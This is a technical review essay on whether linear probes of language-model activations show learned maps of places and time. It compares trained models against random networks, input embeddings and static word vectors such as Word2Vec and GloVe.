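Randomizing all of a model's weights tests whether the probe's score depends on anything the model learned from text. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights tests whether the score depends on the trained layers. A model could easily beat the first baseline but not the second if all its geographic information were in the embeddings of tokens such as "Iowa" and "San". The reverse is hard to imagine, because the second baseline has all the information in the first and more. A paper that reports a margin over "a random network" therefore has to specify which baseline it used.

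The two fully random variants, step-0 and re-randomized networks, also differ from each other. Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomized networks behaved more like the trained ones than the step-0 networks did, and they suspect that weights grow or shrink considerably in training. Larger weights would probably make attention across the tokens of a place name less even, so that a random subset of tokens came through strongly and others hardly at all.

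They studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. A second language model then describes each feature, and the features are scored by how good the descriptions are. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Only the control, the one condition in which a token has no consistent code, scored near chance. Features from random networks also tended to respond to one token or a handful, in late layers as much as in early ones, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens with depth. This would be expected if random layers pass on token identities and add little else.

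### A map from an untrained network

In *Position*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues drew a recognizable map from a network with random weights, as part of a wider argument against treating such maps as signs of intelligence. The result looks like a direct answer to Gurnee and Tegmark, but what it shows depends on the inputs the network received.

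The experiment used the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world file that are in the ten countries at the top of FIFA's football ranking. The inputs were each place's latitude and longitude, blurred with random noise, the file's other columns, and a large number of purely random features, included because most of what Llama-2 read in training had nothing to do with geography. These inputs went through a small untrained network with one hidden layer, which had fewer units than there were inputs. A ridge regression then predicted the true coordinates from the hidden activations. The paper maps the predictions for held-out places, reports no R², and describes the fit as imperfect but useful.

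The blurring was slight. The formula was

$$\text{input} = 0.5 \times \text{coordinate} + 0.5 \times \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 5)$$

Halving the coordinate costs nothing, because the regression can double its weight. Doubling the input gives the coordinate plus $\varepsilon$, so the only damage is an error with a standard deviation of 5° if the 5 is a standard deviation, or 2.2° if it is a variance. An error of 5° would move Paris about as far north as York, which hardly matters on a map of the world. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the places' latitudes and $s$ that of the error, a regression on the blurred latitude alone would reach

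$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

For a spread of 20°, which is plausible for a set that runs from Britain to Argentina, this is 400/425 = 0.94 with the larger error and 0.99 with the smaller. The network's inputs already contained the answer with a little noise. If the inputs still included the ranking, they also identified the country.

The random hidden layer made the task only slightly harder. If all $d$ inputs varied equally and the $h$ hidden units were linear, the units would preserve on average $h/d$ of the variance of any one input. The geometric reason is the same as for $p$ noise features fitting $p/n$ of the training labels. With half as many units as inputs, half of the latitude signal would remain, and a probe could find it.

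Altmeyer and colleagues defend supplying the coordinates by arguing that Llama-2's training data, which included Wikipedia, very probably contained them in some form. But when Gurnee and Tegmark probed the model, its input was a name, not the training data. Any coordinates that Llama-2 had read could affect the activation only through weights changed by training, and Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment leaves out that step. They mention a similar result from image recognition, in which the activations of an untrained network were enough to sort pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. There too the input, the picture itself, contained the answer.

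The experiment shows that random projections preserve coordinates supplied as input. Finding out whether a probe could recover coordinates from a random network given only names would require running the names through the network, which this experiment does not do.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment much closer to this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper proposes guarding against similar false positives in AI research by repeating the whole analysis on many randomized copies of the network and checking whether the real one stands out.

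The spatial test used Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models in its family, and Gurnee and Tegmark's world places data. The probe was a ridge regression with ten-fold cross-validation, fitted to residual-stream activations averaged over all the tokens of a name. The test compared the trained model with 100 copies that kept its trained input embeddings but had new random weights in the layers (the third variant in the table).

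R² was about 0.45 at layer 0, before any layer had acted, and about 0.38 after the last random layer. Random layers lower the score because their output is added to the embeddings and takes up room in the same 768 dimensions. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference reached a Z of about 25. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings.

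A Z of 25 sounds enormous, but it does not measure the size of the advantage. It is

$$Z = \frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - \text{mean}(R^2_{\text{random}})}{\text{SD}(R^2_{\text{random}})}$$

and the denominator is tiny. All 100 copies have the same embeddings and process the same names, and random matrices of this size all have much the same effect, so their scores are nearly identical. If the standard deviation were 0.001, a Z of 25 would be an advantage of 0.025 in R². If it were 0.004, the advantage would be 0.10. A wider network would tend to make the copies still more alike and raise Z without any gain in accuracy. The paper's formal test is also more modest than its Z. With 100 copies, the smallest p-value it can return is 1/101, which means only that the trained network beat them all.

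The paper shows the trained model's final R² only in a plot, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. It gives a Z of about 100 for the layer-0 score against random guessing. If guessing scores about 0, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the random networks' scores have the same spread, a Z of 25 would be an advantage of about 0.11, putting the trained model at about 0.49. The two spreads may differ, so this estimate could be far off, but it fits the paper's description of the improvement as slight.

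The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The trained embeddings alone scored 0.45, so they are a stronger baseline than the same embeddings passed through random layers. If the guess above is right, the trained layers would score 0.11 higher than the random layers but only 0.04 higher than the embeddings.

These figures apply only partly to Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Averaging over tokens gives the probe access to the whole name even at layer 0, where their probe would have only the last token. The model here also has just 160 million parameters, less than a fortieth as many as Llama-2-7B, so the trained layers of a larger model should add much more.

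In the same paper, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from 100 random re-initializations. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. So a trained network can fail this test, but probes for world places passed it in the final layers.

A small model could easily beat every randomized copy of itself and still do worse than a regression on the spelling of the names. *How High Is 0.6?* gets its text-only floors from such a regression, using counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. For the world places the floor is 0.61, well above the 0.45 and 0.38 from Pythia-160M's embeddings. The comparison is uneven, because the counts have many more features than the embeddings' 768 and the regression on them could be nonlinear. On New York City places, even Llama-2-7B did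 worse than the counts, by 0.22 to 0.33.

### How much training adds in other tasks

A random network's performance on a task depends largely on whether the test items share tokens with the training items. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which they share none, using a transformer that other researchers trained to predict the motion of planets. The model divides each axis of space into 7,000 bins and gives each bin its own token, which starts with a random embedding. A linear fit from embeddings to positions has an R² of about 0 before training and 0.86 afterwards. (The fit seems to be scored on the same tokens it was made from, so chance alone would give 768/7,000, or 0.11.) Before training, nothing about the tokens for bins 3,000 and 3,001 shows that the bins are neighbours. An untrained language model would do equally badly if every place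 in the world had its own single token.

At the other extreme, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed Pythia-6.9B at step 0 on prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" The probe got 86% right, where guessing would get 50%. It also got 86% on a version that asked for the smaller number and 89% on true-or-false statements. A random network cannot compare numbers. *Learning to Read Out* attributes the scores to token identity. No pair of numbers appeared in both training and test prompts, but individual numbers did, so the probe could learn a value for each one. If 84 was the larger number in most of its training prompts, it is probably the larger number in a test prompt too. A probe can learn that "Iowa" goes with 42° north in the same way.

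After training, the probe's scores on these tasks rose to between 99% and 100%. The model itself preferred the correct one of two possible answers only 63%, 45% and 51% of the time. He et al. conclude that these probe scores do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

Another of their tasks confirms that random networks preserve some word order. In prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the probe had to tell which of the two people would receive the object. The prompts came in pairs with exactly the same tokens in a different order, so a bag of tokens could not tell them apart, yet the step-0 probe was right 92% of the time. It scored only 60% and 43% on two tests of whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Those tests used nouns that the probe had not seen in training, so codes for individual tokens were little help.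 Training the network raised both scores to 100%.

Place names fall between these cases. State names, "railway station" and "San" recur often, but the distinctive part of a lake's name may occur only once.

The best-known comparison with a random network uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's, so working out the board from the moves takes some computation. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. A nonlinear probe on the seventh layer was wrong 26.2% of the time with random weights and 1.7% with trained ones.

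The random network thus removed half of the error without having learned anything. 93% of its moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the trained network. But a list of moves shows directly which squares have discs on them, and a random network preserves that information. *How High Is 0.6?* calculated that someone who knew who had placed each disc, but ignored all flips, would be wrong about 20% of the time. Reducing the error to 1.7% therefore requires information about the flips.

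By contrast, linear probes on the same networks had an error of 26.7% at best with random weights and 20.4% at best after training, which Li and colleagues considered a marginal improvement. Later researchers relabelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *How High Is 0.6?* repeated this and found that a linear probe was right 99% of the time, compared with 81% for the record without flips. The network had represented the board linearly, but in terms of player and opponent rather than black and white. A small margin over a random network can therefore mean that researchers probed for the wrong variable, rather than that training added little.

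Probes have other weaknesses that a random baseline does not fix. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, point out that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the network. They trained seven language models on Othello and compared the models' representations with each other. They consider the similarity they found stronger evidence than the probes' error rates.

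### The missing score

No one seems to have published a score from a fully untrained network, either Pythia at step 0 or Llama-2 with random weights, for the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. The closest result comes from the dead salmon experiment, which kept the trained embeddings, averaged over tokens and covered only places. There seems to be no untrained score of any kind for years of death.

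The experiment would be easy to run, since the names, the train–test split and Pythia's step-0 weights are all public. Llama-2 would need newly drawn random weights. A few draws should be enough, because random networks of this width differ so little. It would make sense to run the experiment with and without the trained embeddings, and to report results for both the last token and the average over the name's tokens, because with random weights the last token may contain little information about the rest of the name.

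The spelling scores, about 0.6 for both world places and years of death, are a rough guide to how well a probe of a random network would do. The probe should score lower than that, because it would be purely linear and the network's activations hold similar information in a less convenient form, squeezed into a few thousand numbers. A score well above 0.6 would be surprising. The random codes of two unrelated tokens have a typical inner product of 0.036 in 768 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096, so tokens are harder to tell apart in a narrow random network than in a wide one. Pythia-160M at step 0 would therefore be too weak a baseline for Llama-2-7B, and a fair baseline would need the same number of dimensions as Llama-2-7B.

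## How much is already in the input embeddings?

A trained model's input embeddings, taken before any layer has acted on them, are a baseline between an untrained network and the fully trained one. In the dead salmon experiment, the embeddings of a very small model predicted the coordinates of world places with an R² of about 0.45. Barenholtz tested the embeddings of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on the places and the historical figures, and scored them on the same test items as the deeper layers.

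### The last-token problem

At layer 0, no information has moved between tokens. Llama-2 and Pythia both handle word order inside attention, so a token's vector doesn't record its position either. A probe at the last token of "Iowa's Dallas County" therefore receives only the vector for "County". It receives the same vector for "Texas's Dallas County", so it must predict the same location for both. The best any probe could do is predict the average location of all names that end in the same token.

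Names without a word like "County" often end in a token that is even less helpful. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Calgary", which the model receives as "Cal", "g" and "ary". Since nearly all the names span several tokens, the layer-0 probe usually has only the final fragment of a name to work from.

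By layer 24, the vector at the same position can reflect the whole name. Comparing the two layers therefore mixes the effect of the layers' computation with the effect of giving the probe access to the other tokens. To avoid this, Barenholtz averaged the input embeddings over all of a name's tokens, which gives the probe the whole name without any processing by the layers.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
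|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average input embedding | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected deeper layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, last token | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average input embedding | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected deeper layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The selected layer is the one that did best on a held-back part of the training data. It is layer 24 in every case except Pythia on historical figures, where it is layer 28.

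For places, using only the last token lowers the layer-0 score surprisingly little. That token's embedding alone gives an R² of about 0.5, and averaging over the whole name adds only 0.02 to 0.04, about a tenth of the rise from layer 0 to the selected layer. For year of death, averaging recovers about half of that rise (0.21 of 0.47 in Llama-2 and 0.18 of 0.36 in Pythia).

The difference probably arises because place names often end in an informative piece, such as "County" or "station", while a person's name usually ends in a piece of a surname and has its other clues to the period earlier. This is a guess, because Barenholtz does not break the scores down by last token.

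After averaging, the selected layer's margin in Llama-2 is 0.35 for latitude, 0.28 for longitude and 0.26 for year of death. In Pythia, the corresponding margins are 0.24, 0.19 and 0.18.

The two models' averaged embeddings score almost exactly the same, even though Llama-2 is much larger and was trained on about seven times as much text (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the extra text explains why the Llama-2 models beat the Pythia models on their probes. If so, the extra text improves what the layers do for these tasks but hardly improves the embeddings.

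### What training put into the embeddings

These embeddings are themselves a product of training, so subtracting their score isolates what the layers add, not what training as a whole adds.

A little algebra shows what the trained embeddings could contribute. If a name has $m$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$, and the probe has weights $w$ and an intercept $b$, its prediction from the average is

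$$\hat{y} = b + w \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j, \qquad \ell_j = b + w \cdot e_j$$

In effect, the probe assigns each token in the vocabulary a latitude and places a name at the average of its tokens' latitudes. A regression on random codes for the tokens has the same form. Trained embeddings have the advantage that tokens with similar vectors get similar latitudes. If the vectors for "Nebraska" and "Iowa" are close together, the probe can place a name containing "Nebraska" roughly right even if no name in its training data contained that word.

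This advantage may be small with tens of thousands of training names, because the common tokens all occur often enough for the probe to learn their latitudes directly. The spelling regressions in *How High Is 0.6?* scored about 0.6 for both world places and year of death, while the averaged embeddings scored 0.56 and 0.52. The comparison favours the spelling regressions because they were more flexible, and the test items differed slightly, but it gives no sign that the trained embeddings predict location or date better than the text of the name alone.

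The formula also shows that a linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot adjust a token's contribution to suit the tokens around it. Suppose "New", "York", "London" and "Delhi" are one token each, and the probe has learned longitudes of −1° for York, 0° for London and 77° for Delhi. Putting New York at −74° requires a longitude of −147° for "New", because (−147 − 1)/2 = −74. Putting New London, in Connecticut, at −72° requires a similar −144°, but leaving New Delhi at 77° requires 77°. No single value places all three cities correctly. That would require a response to the combination of tokens.

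### Joining, identifying and retrieving

The layers could raise R² by joining the tokens of a name into one unit, identifying which place or person the name refers to, or retrieving facts about that place or person, such as a place's country. Research on how models recall facts gives some idea of where each happens.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) treats joining tokens as the first stage of a model's processing and finds that attention in the early layers concentrates on nearby tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this joining in Llama-2-7B by artificially splitting single-token words in two. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". When they copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final vector moved about halfway towards "poor". Copying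 from before that layer had no effect, because the last position still held only its own token, "or", in both runs.

When the pairs shared their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, and copying the MLP's output closed about half of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines the two. In models that encode position as Llama-2 does, this takes one to five layers. Their method needs a one-token version of each word for comparison, so they could not test it on real multi-token names, which may take more layers to combine.

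The model also has to link a name to the right thing. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes an experiment with "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna-13B, a model built on Llama. The researchers took the vector at the last token, "Wales", from successive layers and inserted each one into a prompt that elicits a description. Given vectors from the first three layers, the model described a country. It described a royal title given those from the fourth and fifth, and Diana herself given the one from the sixth. A probe for coordinates at the second layer would thus have found Wales. This is one hand-picked example, but descriptions of 200 popular subjects also grew more like the subjects' Wikipedia descriptions over roughly the first five layers. The descriptions of obscure subjects were much worse.

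Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found signs of the same step in individual neurons. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most consistently to the name in different prompts. That neuron was in the first six layers for 198 of the entities. In the cases they tested, the same neuron often responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages. In 131 cases, reversing the neuron's output damaged recall of facts about that entity but not about others. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models they tried.

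Some names are ambiguous even when complete. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) scored how well a model's vectors separate different things that share a name. In Llama-2-7B the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the state no longer mixed. But Sakata and colleagues gave the model a sentence containing the name, and repeated it so that the second mention could use the whole sentence as context. Gurnee and Tegmark's standard prompt contains only the name, so using context to choose between two Georgias cannot explain the rise in their scores. Recognizing a name that has only one likely referent still could.

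The clearest evidence on retrieval comes from Pythia-2.8B, one of the models that Barenholtz probed. In a post on factual recall, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced how it recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model already predicted correctly. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last position. For two-token names, the team could replace this step with a sum of one vector per token and lose only a little accuracy. At that point a linear probe predicts the sport poorly. The MLPs in the next five layers turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear probe predicts the sport with about 90% accuracy. This works almost as well when the model receives only the name, as the models do in Gurnee and Tegmark's study.

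So gathering the tokens in one place does little alone to help a linear probe, which is consistent with the modest scores of the averaged embeddings. The probe improves when an MLP responds to the combination of tokens, as it would have to for "New Delhi".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the same average of input embeddings as Barenholtz's baseline. They took the 50 vocabulary items that a vector most strongly suggests and measured what share appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The average embedding scored about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, while the upper-layer vector for the last token of the subject's name scored close to 50%. In GPT-2, blocking the early MLPs cut the last token's score by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for blocking attention. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025),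 in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, also found that early MLPs matter most in GPT and Llama models, but that early attention matters more in models based on Qwen.

By this measure, the embeddings hold less than a quarter of what the upper layers do, whereas their R² for coordinates is nearly two thirds of Llama-2's at the selected layer. Part of the gap may be an artifact, because converting vectors into words is less reliable near the input, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The two measures also test different things. A ridge probe learns from thousands of labelled names, and its R² can be high even if it only places names in the right part of the world. Someone who knows only that a name sounds Polish can predict the town's latitude fairly well without knowing anything else about it.

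Geva and colleagues also found that the best single token in a name scored much higher than the average, at 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. Averaging dilutes an informative token with uninformative ones. A probe given each token's embedding separately might therefore do better than Barenholtz's, so the averaged scores are a lower bound on what the embeddings contain.

### What rising R² can show

Barenholtz lists the rise in accuracy across layers as one of the three main observations used to support the case for world models. Using a layer-0 score at the last token as the baseline exaggerates that rise, slightly for places and a great deal for dates. Most of the rise for places remains after correcting for this, so the layers do make location much easier to read.

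In one sense, the model's layers add no information about a place's location, since anyone with an atlas could already find it from the name. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this kind of information from usable information, which is what a given kind of probe can extract. Computation can increase usable information but not the first kind. The layers' weights supply the knowledge an atlas would, and the rise in R² over the input embeddings measures how much the layers help a linear probe.

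Hewitt and colleagues also point out that subtracting the baseline's score from a layer's score can understate what the layer contributes, because the layer may have lost information that the baseline contains. They therefore give the probe the baseline and the activation together, then subtract the score of the baseline alone. Such a loss could happen with names, since Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B the last token of a name quickly loses information about which tokens make up the name, including the last token itself. This finding also makes it unlikely that the deeper layers score well just by accumulating the name's tokens, as an untrained network might.

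It is harder to say how much of the rise is joining and how much is retrieval. Barenholtz argues that joining multi-token names does not explain the gap, since averaging the embeddings does not close it, and that most of the gain comes from processing in context. This goes a little too far, because averaging gives the probe all the tokens but does not join them in Busigin and Pinter's sense, where an MLP responds to the particular combination. Recognizing "Cal", "g" and "ary" as Calgary could account for a good part of the gain, especially if the vector for Calgary then resembles the vectors for other Canadian cities. Single-token names would make a cleaner test because they need no joining, but there are few of them and most are probably famous.

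The timing suggests that retrieval contributes. Sakata and colleagues' scores for telling entities apart peak at around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2-7B and then decline. They consider this consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's results, but Gurnee and Tegmark's R² keeps rising until about layer 16, halfway through the model. If the model has largely identified which place a name refers to by layer 8, the later gains would have to come from what it retrieves about the place. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different inputs and measures.

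Even if the rise in R² came entirely from retrieval, it would not show that the model had built a map. The probe for athletes' sports improves over the early layers of Pythia-2.8B in much the same way, and that is not evidence that the model arranges baseball, basketball and football in a space. R² would also climb through the early layers and then level off if the model retrieved only each place's country and the probe supplied the geography, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raised.

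## How much do static word vectors recover?

Static word vectors, unlike the input embeddings, come from a system separate from the language model. That system is much simpler, with no layers and no way of combining the words of a name. It gives each word one fixed vector, based on the other words that occur near it in a large collection of text. If a probe can predict coordinates from these vectors, then associations between words are enough to produce some of the R² that Gurnee and Tegmark reported.

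### From word company to a vector

Word2Vec, in its most common form, goes through the text word by word and trains each word's vector to predict its neighbours within a few positions. The vector moves towards those of words that do occur nearby and away from those of words drawn at random. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then looks for vectors whose inner products match the logarithms of the counts:

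$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$, and the offsets $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ account for how common each word is. fastText works like Word2Vec but builds a word's vector from vectors for the character sequences in it. "Grimsby" and "Whitby" therefore share a component for the ending "-by", even if they appear in different contexts.

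All of these methods capture something close to the pointwise mutual information of two words:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. If "snow" occurs near "Helsinki" three times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A row of these numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, shows how much more or less often than chance each word occurs near "Helsinki". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) treats word vectors as a compressed version of the table of these rows for every word, which keeps only the few hundred strongest patterns.

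Most of the names that Gurnee and Tegmark used have several words, so Barenholtz represents each name by the average of its words' vectors. As with averaged input embeddings, a linear probe then cannot place New York, New London and New Delhi all correctly. Each word also has only one vector for all its uses, so the vector for "Victoria" mixes the contexts of a queen, a lake, an Australian state and a Canadian city.

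### Earlier maps from word company

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They sampled three to five million words from each of three newspapers and computed the similarity between each pair of 50 of the largest US cities. For this they used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of which words occur in which paragraphs. They arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, without using any true coordinates. With the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32. The *New York Times* and *Los Angeles Times* gave correlations between 0.29 and 0.44.

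Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could look similar just because both appear next to "Tennessee". Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with direct co-occurrences in a general corpus of a trillion words, and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. For comparison, they asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet, and the correlation between the averaged marks and the true coordinates was above 0.8.

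A probe has an advantage over this method because it is trained on places with known coordinates. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, measured how much that helps. They used Word2Vec vectors of 1,000 numbers, learned from news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The similarity between two cities' vectors had a correlation of −0.45 with the distance between the cities (negative because similarity falls with distance). They then trained a regression on 60% of the cities to predict latitude and longitude. For the test cities, the distances between predicted positions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances. For countries, the correlation strengthened only from −0.36 to 0.49. The regression had about 990 training cities but only about 156 training countries, which is consistent with the suspicion that earlier correlations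 were weak because there were too few examples. Gurnee and Tegmark describe earlier work as using a few hundred well-known cities and finding weak correlations, which fits Louwerse and Zwaan's work much better than this result.

Gupta and colleagues also predicted hundreds of other facts about countries, such as fertility rates and calling codes. Of all the numeric groups, they predicted location best. Some of the errors seem to come from the words that appear near place names. The regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, which are perhaps the islands that people most often describe as beautiful.

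In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) compared many kinds of word vector on 440 cities with one-word names. They trained a ridge regression on 124 prominent cities, spread evenly over the globe, and tested it on the other 316. The table shows selected results. The last column is the share of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted map that are also among its ten nearest in reality.

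| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Correct among ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 10,040 | 3% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 | 22% |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 2,044 | 26% |
| Word2Vec | 1,985 | 27% |
| fastText | 1,686 | 34% |
| LSA | 1,437 | 42% |

Random vectors did as badly as placing cities on the globe at random, which gives an average error of 10,007 km, a quarter of the Earth's circumference. The real vectors put most cities in the right part of the world but were much less reliable about which cities were neighbours. Konkol and colleagues checked the worst errors by hand and found that most involved cities that share a name with someone or something more famous. Mentions of Kobe Bryant had distorted the vector for Kobe, and mentions of Otto von Bismarck had distorted the one for Bismarck, North Dakota.

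These small tests can isolate the information in the word vectors, which a large test cannot. Each city's name is a single word that occurs once in the dataset, so a list of which words a test name contains would be useless to the probe. Any success with Word2Vec, GloVe or LSA vectors must therefore come from the contexts in which the names appeared in the vectors' training text. fastText could also be using their spelling. In a dataset with thousands of railway stations and counties, the probe can learn where words like "station" and "county" belong from the training labels alone.

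### Word2Vec against BERT and GPT-2

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, ran the same probes on word vectors and language models. Their data covered 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The language models were GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which, unlike GPT-2, use the words on both sides of a gap. Liétard and colleagues put each name into three sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X", and averaged the name's activations over the last four layers. Word2Vec needs no sentence, so they used its 300-dimensional vectors, trained on Google News, directly.

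They trained each probe on 80% of the cities and measured its average error in kilometres on the rest. They then shuffled the coordinates among the cities, trained the probe again, and averaged the error over ten such shuffles. Their score is the share of this control error that the real labels remove:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with true coordinates}}{\text{error with shuffled coordinates}}$$

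The linear probe was a Lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights where ridge penalizes their squares. The nonlinear probe was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For cities, they gave these results:

| Input | Linear: error (km) | Linear: reduction | Nonlinear: error (km) | Nonlinear: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 0.666 |
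| BERT | 3,780 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 0.424 |

Word2Vec performed best with the nonlinear probe and BERT-large with the linear one. GPT-2, the only one of these models that processes text from left to right like Llama-2, performed worst with both probes.

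Error reductions are misleading as a comparison of the two probes. All five language models had larger errors in kilometres with the nonlinear probe, even though error reduction rose for every input. BERT-large's error rose from 3,077 to 3,315 km, but its error reduction rose from 0.555 to 0.585 because the control error also rose, from about 6,900 to about 8,000 km. The linear probe can't learn much from shuffled labels, so it presumably predicts something like the average position, while the nonlinear probe fits the shuffled labels and then makes wild predictions for new cities. Only Word2Vec really improved with the nonlinear probe, and its error of 2,612 km is the smallest in the table.

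BERT-large's lead with the linear probe is also uncertain, because the ranking may partly reflect the scale of the vectors. Liétard and colleagues fixed the Lasso penalty in advance instead of tuning it for each input. A fixed penalty puts vectors made of small numbers at a disadvantage, since they need larger weights to produce the same prediction.

Word2Vec had far more training text than BERT and BERT-large, 150 billion words against 3.3 billion by Liétard and colleagues' figures. They concluded that the language models did not do significantly better than Word2Vec, and that all the models had limited geographical knowledge, enough to identify a place's continent but not its precise position. They also found that the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the small ones. Llama-2-7B is far larger than any of these models and learned from hundreds of times as much text as BERT, so the 2021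 result does not establish how it would compare with Word2Vec.

In the same study, the average similarity of two cities' Word2Vec vectors was 0.51 if the cities were in the same country and 0.24 if they were not. The figures were 0.77 and 0.65 in BERT-large, and 0.90 and 0.89 in GPT-2. Activations in BERT-large and GPT-2 all point in roughly the same direction, which shrinks the difference between the two figures, but the grouping by country is clear in the Word2Vec vectors even without training a probe.

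### Barenholtz's first test

In the first version of *World Properties without World Models* (March 2026), Barenholtz fitted ridge probes to the GloVe and Word2Vec vectors of 100 cities and 194 historical figures. The probes reached an R² of 0.66 to 0.87 for the cities' coordinates and about 0.5 for the figures' dates. The best city score cannot be compared with the 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2-7B, because Barenholtz used different cities and far too few of them.

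Holding out a fifth of 100 cities leaves about 80 for training and 20 for testing. Each vector has 300 numbers, so the probe has nearly four weights per training city and could fit all 80 latitudes exactly even if the vectors were noise. The ridge penalty prevents this, but the fitted weights still depend heavily on which 80 cities are in the training set.

Twenty test cities are also too few to measure the result. Suppose that the probe is fixed and that its predictions and the true values follow a normal distribution. The standard error of R² on $n$ test items is then roughly

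$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{R^2}\,(1-R^2)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a true R² of 0.75 and 20 cities, the standard error of R² is 0.10, so a different 20 cities could easily have given 0.65 or 0.85. That is almost the whole range of the published scores. With an R² of 0.5 and 6,700 test places, it is below 0.01.

One misplaced city can lower R² substantially. If the latitudes of the 20 cities have a standard deviation of 20°, the denominator of R² is 20 × 400 = 8,000, and an R² of 0.75 corresponds to squared errors that sum to 2,000. If the probe then places one city 40° too far north instead of correctly, which is about the difference in latitude between Nairobi and Madrid, the sum rises by 1,600 and R² falls to 0.55.

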